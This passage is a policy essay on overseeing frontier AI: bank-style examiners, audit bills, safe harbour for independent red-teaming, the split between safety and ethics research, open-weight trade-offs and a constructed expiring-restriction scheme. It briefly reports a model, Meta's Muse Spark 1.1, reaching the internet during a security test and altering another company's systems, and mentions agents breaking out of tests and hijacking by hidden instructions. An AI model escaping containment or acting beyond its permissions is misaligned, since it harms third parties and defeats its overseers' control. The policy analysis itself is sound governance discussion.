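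A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and if they find that it has taken dangerous risks, the regulator can order it to stop. METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act. American law also bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator, which is stricter than METR's rule about job offers.

Banks pay for their supervision without choosing the supervisor, and frontier AI companies could do the same. A regulator would collect a fee from every company, which could be lower for small developers, and assign the evaluators itself. Evaluators would not need to please a company to work there again. The Accenture arrangement is closer to the auditing of listed companies, where the client hires and pays the auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services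 to the companies whose accounts they check, because a firm that hopes to sell advice may go easy on the accounts.

Anthropic's evaluators make more of their findings public than bank examiners do. Examiners send their reports to the regulator and the bank, and the law generally keeps these reports confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Depositors learned this only from the Federal Reserve's later review. The examiners had access and legal powers and had correctly identified the bank's problems, but they did not act in time.

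Bank examination is therefore a good model for making a company obey, but not for informing the public. That weakness is tolerable in banking partly because banks must also publish audited accounts, which investors and journalists can read. A frontier developer that admitted examiners but published as little as OpenAI did about GPT-4 would be asking the public for more trust than banks receive.

### Laws that would require audits

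Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the voluntary White House accord by requiring frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The federal FRONTIER Act would require such audits for large developers nationwide and license the auditors.

Licensing auditors would remove some bad ones, but a developer could still pick the friendliest organisation on the list. The federal audit also checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully approve a company that followed a weak one. In May, METR examined the more useful question of whether Anthropic's evidence supported the company's conclusion.

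Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the examiners. Under AB 1405, anyone who carried out an AI audit required by state law would first have to enrol on a public register, and people could report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The bill itself would not have required developers to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries its model caused.

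SB 813's reward would attract developers, but it could also encourage certifiers to compete for their business by requiring less of them. If a certifier was careless, people harmed by the certified model would still find it harder to win in court. Many ethics researchers want to hold developers liable for the harm they cause, and this bill would have weakened that liability in exchange for an examination whose evidence the victims might never see. AB 1405's register is less ambitious but safer, because it adds a way to complain about auditors without reducing anyone else's rights.

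### A safe harbour for researchers nobody invited

Evaluators who enter by invitation study what the company has agreed to let them study. Other researchers test models by buying access like any customer, and they risk losing it. Many companies forbid users to defeat a model's safeguards, yet someone who wants to know whether the safeguards work has to try. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers for two promises:

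- The legal promise is not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow sensible rules for reporting the flaws they find.
- The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for this work, with an independent review when the company and a researcher disagree about whether the work was legitimate.

The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project without any lawsuit. The independent review also stops the company from deciding alone who counts as a good-faith researcher. According to the proposal, special access programmes for researchers are not an adequate substitute, because the company selects the participants and may prefer people whose questions suit it.

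More than 100 researchers backed the idea in an open letter in March 2024, but companies have adopted it only in part. Several already promised not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, but those promises do not always cover research on bias or harmful answers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have protected some AI research from a law against bypassing digital locks. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard promise for AI research in January 2026, but companies do not have to adopt it.

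Safety researchers reasonably worry about the idea because a criminal trying to get Fable 5 to write an exploit would send much the same requests as a researcher, and might claim to be one. Registering researchers beforehand would help, but would bring back the problem of who approves them. The worry hardly applies to most studies of discrimination, because comparing a model's advice to applicants with different names does not require defeating a safeguard.

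Safe harbour and embedded access allow different kinds of scrutiny. An independent researcher under safe harbour can choose a question without anyone's permission and publish the whole test so that others can repeat it. But that researcher sees only how a released model answers, and could not have found the gap between Anthropic's public and private risk reports.

### What the examiners do not examine

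The examiners now inside the companies look almost entirely at catastrophic risk. METR studies automated research and the danger that models will act against their developers. SecureBio reviews biological and chemical weapons. Faculty will test whether models behave as intended and whether their safeguards hold. None of this work covers what Anthropic's suppliers pay data workers, whether its models treat job applicants unfairly, or how the company deals with smaller rivals.

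Two of the limits on METR's access would hinder an examiner looking into these matters. Customer data is off limits, and discrimination often becomes visible only in how a bank or an employer uses a model. Legally privileged material is also off limits, and it may include much of what a company has written about copyright claims. Both limits are reasonable, since customers expect privacy and companies need confidential legal advice. But none of the limits prevents an embedded evaluator from reading contracts with data-labelling firms, and Anthropic could add that task now without helping its rivals.

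Each company chooses its examiners and agrees the terms with them, so it decides what they cover. Amodei's proposed law would give part of that decision to Congress, but the dangers he lists for compulsory testing do not include labour, discrimination or competition. Labour inspectors, civil rights agencies and competition authorities can already legally demand records, which METR cannot, but they have few staff who understand how developers train a frontier model. A legislature could give those agencies their own technical examiners and a right of entry. The people who set the remit would then at least answer to voters. That is closer to what Gebru and her colleagues asked for in 2023 than any arrangement between a developer and an evaluator it chooses.

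## Proposals meant to serve both aims

A civil rights agency hiring its own technical examiners would need people who understand both discrimination and how developers train frontier models. Few researchers have worked on both. Two studies have measured how separate safety research and ethics research are, and several proposals are meant to give researchers in each field something they want.

### How far apart the two fields are

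Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to find the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Only 609 of those matched both safety and ethics keywords.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were between people in the same field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairings of a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when field labels were assigned at random, so the separation looks real. The evidence is weaker for their claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 per cent of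 authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent with random labels, because a few prolific people link everyone else in most research networks. More than half of the 4,564 authors had also matched keywords from both lists over their careers, so many touch on the other field's subjects even if they rarely write with its specialists.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored all but 19 papers, which had no full text online, on how directly they dealt with the other field's views and how far they combined the two fields' concerns.

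| Group | Deals with the other field's views | Combines the two fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Substantially | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Substantially | Substantially | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Substantially | Little | 32 |

The first group, disengagement, makes up 95.4 per cent of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the group would also include a paper on errors in image recognition that simply didn't mention the other field. The counts for the small groups are also rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was modest, and it became substantial only after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers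 to confront the other field (1.48 per cent against 0.34), while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields (2.14 per cent against 1.19).

A second model sorted the arguments in the 163 papers outside the first group into 15 themes. Only the theme of openness and security received significantly different amounts of attention from different groups of papers. Many of the coexistence and bridging papers treated openness as a matter of misuse and staged release. Some bridging papers also discussed who controls AI systems and who can afford to use them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that this theme contains the central disagreement about how much centralised control is justified, and that technical answers are still missing because nobody has properly combined the work on misuse with the work on power.

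Attention to the institutions that would supervise a restriction has also been uneven. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side but in only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side. The numbers are small, but safety researchers seem to be doing most of the design work on audits and incident reports, and ethics researchers may later dislike the result.

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conferences with mixed review panels, and tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly. Researchers could do all of this and still disagree about whether a developer should publish a model's weights. Five other proposals would require more, and the table gives a judgement of what each side would gain and lose.

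| Proposal | Safety researchers gain | They give up | Ethics researchers gain | They give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on policies, not reasons | Support for tests and incident reports | Laws written only around catastrophe | Support for disclosure and liability | Some freedom to attack the case about extinction |
| Coalition against concentrated power | Allies against industry lobbying | Good relations with some companies | Money and attention for limits on corporate power | Distance from people whose forecasts they reject |
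| Safety work on open models | More people finding and fixing faults | Control over who has the model | Inspection without a company's permission | Little, but data and labour may stay hidden |
| Antitrust relief for open releases | Cooperation against theft | Control over the weights released | Cheaper models and more competition | Part of the protection that antitrust law gives |
| Public computing and equal treatment | Supervised machines for large experiments | A small number of capable developers | Less dependence on three companies | Public money, much of it spent on chips |

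### Agreement on policies without agreement on reasons

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested borrowing the incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who share an urgent practical problem but cannot settle a disagreement of principle agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Governments with very different philosophies did this when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A safety researcher might support compulsory incident reports as an early warning that people are losing control of AI systems, and an ethics researcher might support them as a record of whom those systems harm.

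The researchers would have to act first, by listing such measures and lobbying for them together. Stix and Maas feared that if researchers kept quarrelling, officials would treat them as a set of interest groups. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a public dispute between two leading scientists in 2003 left people with a caricature of the subject.

Nobody has deliberately tried this on a large scale. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 Transformer essay by a member of the safety camp, says both camps supported the European AI Act and President Biden's since-revoked executive order.

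The two camps' different reasons for supporting a proposal lead to disagreement when someone has to write the details. Both favour transparency, but SB 53 makes developers report on catastrophic risk and not on data workers' pay. Supporters of joint proposals can reply that the camps should agree on specific wording, not just a general principle. One incident form, for example, could cover both an agent that broke out of a test and a system that wrongly refused people benefits. This approach works for reporting but not for open weights, where the two sides often want opposite policies.

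### A coalition against concentrated power

Transformer calls on the camps to fight the industry's lobbyists together. It reports that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, and that Meta had 30 lobbyists working on AI in the United States. The essay also suggests that Meta may have encouraged the quarrel, since one of its executives, Nick Clegg, had urged people to focus on current problems instead of speculative ones.

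In a more ambitious version of the argument, the harms have a common source. A few companies can make decisions that affect everyone, with little oversight, which is dangerous whether their models turn out to be unreliable text generators or superhuman agents. Campaigners can therefore support competition cases, copyright suits and liability laws without agreeing about future capabilities. Campaign groups and trade unions would have to start such a coalition, and courts and legislatures would have to respond.

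The best test so far of cooperation between the two camps came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. Groups from both camps had opposed the limit, along with state officials and child-safety campaigners. This was easier than drafting a good law together, because the coalition did not have to agree on what the states should do with their powers.

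Concentrated power is also not the source of every danger that safety researchers fear. Breaking up the largest companies would not stop a small start-up from publishing a model that could help design a pathogen. A coalition can answer that its members need to share only one demand at a time and may campaign separately on everything else. This is sensible political advice, but it does not resolve the dispute about restriction, and members might soften what they say about open weights to keep their allies.

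### Safety research on open models

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) presents the results. Its contributors include staff of Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Deborah Raji, whom Transformer lists among the critics of the safety camp.

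Some proposals treat safety as a property of a whole system, in which whoever builds a product on an open model would add filters, tests and monitoring around it. If these tools are open too, other people can check and improve them. For instance, Google's Gemma Scope gives outsiders tools for splitting the internal signals of its Gemma 2 models into features that a person can try to interpret. Testers with an open model can also see the probabilities behind its answers and work out how often a filter errs, which some closed services make impossible.

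This depends more on developers, universities and funders than on legislators. The convening's research agenda fed into the French government's AI summit of February 2025. François and colleagues admit large gaps, including a shortage of tests for images and many languages, weak defences against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, and few ways for the communities most harmed by AI to take part.

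Openness would give ethics researchers a practical way to inspect AI. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that civil rights advocates value openness for checking whether AI discriminates in employment, housing and credit. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants could not agree whether openness was a goal or only a means, or whether it should be compulsory.

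Open tools protect honest businesses, which are most of the users, from their own products' mistakes. They do not stop a deliberate attacker, because a criminal who downloads the model will not install the filters. thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risk. The convening's programme is worth funding, but it has to be combined with some limit on the most dangerous models.

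### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

In the Manhattan Institute paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose an explicit trade. Frontier developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. Under the proposal, a developer that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

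Their main concern is China, whose open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models. American releases come at irregular intervals, so businesses cannot plan around them.

Congress would have to pass the exemption, and somebody would have to run the evaluations. Nobody has tried the exchange. SmarterX describes a similar but voluntary approach at Thinking Machines Lab, which it says widens access in stages, from a monitored service to open weights, when the evidence supports it.

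AI Central, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. Congress could leave thresholds to the evaluator and limit the relief to shared warnings about attacks and thefts.

The release side is harder to get right. Gupta and colleagues say that the models must be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to give away trade secrets, and they admit that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow. There may also come a point when no model meets them. The best Chinese open models are only 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, so an American developer could not compete by releasing a year-old model. If a half-year-old model is already too dangerous to publish, the developer releases nothing. Unless the exemption then lapses, the developer keeps both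 its legal protection and its secrets, which gives it a reason to hope that its own models fail the evaluation.

### Public computing and equal treatment

Small developers depend on large ones for models and on cloud companies for chips. Governments could reduce the dependence on cloud companies by paying for computing capacity for universities, charities and small firms. Such capacity should suit safety researchers better than open weights do, because the operator of a public data centre can see who is running a large experiment and stop it.

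*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) addresses dependence on models by proposing a duty of equal treatment like those that once applied to railways and telephone companies. The duty would bar Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, cutting off a customer for competing with them, or using a customer's data to copy its product. The paper's main example is Windsurf, a maker of programming tools. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company.

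Congress or state legislatures could impose the duty. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already forbids similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI. Trials of public computing are small. The American government began a pilot scheme for researchers in 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a body to plan a public computing cluster in the state.

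A provider can use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor. Anthropic must be able to turn away a customer who wants to attack hospitals, and an outsider may be unable to tell that refusal from one like Windsurf received. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid only "unjust" discrimination, so a provider could still refuse a customer on real safety grounds. Someone other than the provider would then have to judge which grounds are real, using rules that the customer could read beforehand.

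### A constructed example of a restriction that expires

The same need arises whenever a developer or government withholds a model. The example below is constructed, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a developer has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and that a law sets out this procedure:

1. **Criteria.** A public agency publishes its tests in advance and may revise them every three months. A developer must withhold a model if, with its safeguards removed, it takes over a simulated company network in at least 3 of 10 attempts and no freely available model can do so.
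2. **Decision.** The agency tests all frontier models, open or closed, within 45 days. Large developers pay for it through a compulsory fee, and its staff may not own shares in them. This model succeeds 4 times in 10 and the best public model never does, so the agency restricts it and publishes its reasons.
3. **Access for defenders.** The developer keeps the weights secure and blocks hacking requests from ordinary customers. Any organisation that maintains software or runs an essential service can apply to the agency for the full model, under published conditions.
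4. **Research and disclosure.** Universities, journalists and civil rights groups can study the full model in a secure public computing centre and publish without the developer's approval. The agency may remove only instructions for an attack. The developer must disclose its data sources, data workers' pay and yearly energy use.
5. **Appeal.** The developer, a rejected applicant or a public-interest group can appeal to an independent tribunal, which rules within 30 days. The restriction stays in force meanwhile.
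6. **Expiry.** After six months, the public gets the full model as a hosted service unless the agency repeats the tests and shows that the criteria still apply. The weights stay private until the agency publishes a decision to free them, and the tribunal can order it to decide.

Hosted access and weights need different rules when a restriction ends because a developer can close a hosted service that the agency opened too early, but cannot recall released weights. Six months falls within the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. By then a comparable open model may be about to appear, and defenders will have had time to repair their most serious flaws.

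Parts of this have been under discussion for years. The NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government help independent researchers get access to some closed models and write criteria for testing models before developers publish their weights. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also calls for compulsory, independent review that continues after release. In August 2026 the White House instead chose a voluntary review of frontier models, which, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, does not cover open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that officials do not plan to publish the framework, so a developer's critics cannot check whether officials applied it fairly. Exempting open-weight models also leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse.

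Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* describes a case where this matters. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which would need less scrutiny than its predecessor under the White House's approach. In the constructed example, both versions would face the same tests.

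#### Objections the design meets, and what remains

An agency like this could fail if it had too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which the evaluator cannot block a release and the developer may go ahead if the evaluator misses its deadline. The hypothetical agency can block releases, so a staff shortage would delay developers instead of letting dangerous models through. The workload looks manageable. If five developers each submitted four models a year and each review took 45 days, two or three reviews would be under way at a time, on average.

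The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* makes two other arguments against compulsory testing, that only the largest companies can absorb months of delay and that a test is out of date within days once people start modifying an open model.

| Objection | What the design does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or officials choose users in secret | Published conditions, reasons and an appeal | The agency may still write conditions that suit large organisations |
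| Small developers cannot afford the review | Large developers pay for it | A delay of 45 days hurts a small company more |
| Tests go stale when people modify a model | The agency tests without safeguards | Later tools may add abilities that nobody tested |
| Outsiders learn too little | Research access and compulsory disclosure | Readers must trust the agency about the attack details it removes |
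| Foreign developers will publish anyway | A new comparison after six months | The restriction buys only as much time as foreign models lag |
| The leaders keep their advantage | Public access after six months | The developer can use the full model internally from the first day |

Internal use is the most serious gap for anyone worried about the concentration of power. For six months, the developer's staff could use the model to build its successor while outsiders could not. The 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's second essay on pacing would narrow the gap only while the wait lasted.

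#### When the danger does not fade

The expiry date works for hacking because people can repair software. If the model's dangerous ability is instead to help a small team make a new virus, six months is too short to prepare a defence, because vaccines take years. The agency would repeat its tests every six months and renew the restriction each time. After five years it would have renewed the restriction nine times, always lawfully and with good reasons, and the temporary measure would have become permanent. A limit on renewals would be worse, because the public would then get the model on a date unrelated to its danger.

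The developer could still lift part of the restriction by opening the hosted model for all uses except hazardous biology, which a filter would block. It could not release the weights with the same exception unless someone found a way to remove the dangerous knowledge so that fine-tuning could not restore it. So one company would hold the full model indefinitely, and the state would keep rivals from obtaining it. Safety researchers would mostly accept this, but it is close to the outcome ethics researchers have warned about since 2023.

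Some changes would make it more tolerable. The legislature, rather than the agency, could vote on any restriction that lasted longer than two years. The law could require the developer to treat its customers equally, as Ramzanali and Wheeler want, so that it could not use its legal monopoly over the weights to favour some of them over others. The public computing centre could keep its copy for researchers even if the company retired the model, though a second copy would be another target for theft.

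None of these changes brings the end of the restriction any closer. Doing so would require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, faster vaccine production and stocks of protective equipment. A government that wanted the weights released to the public would have to pay for these measures.
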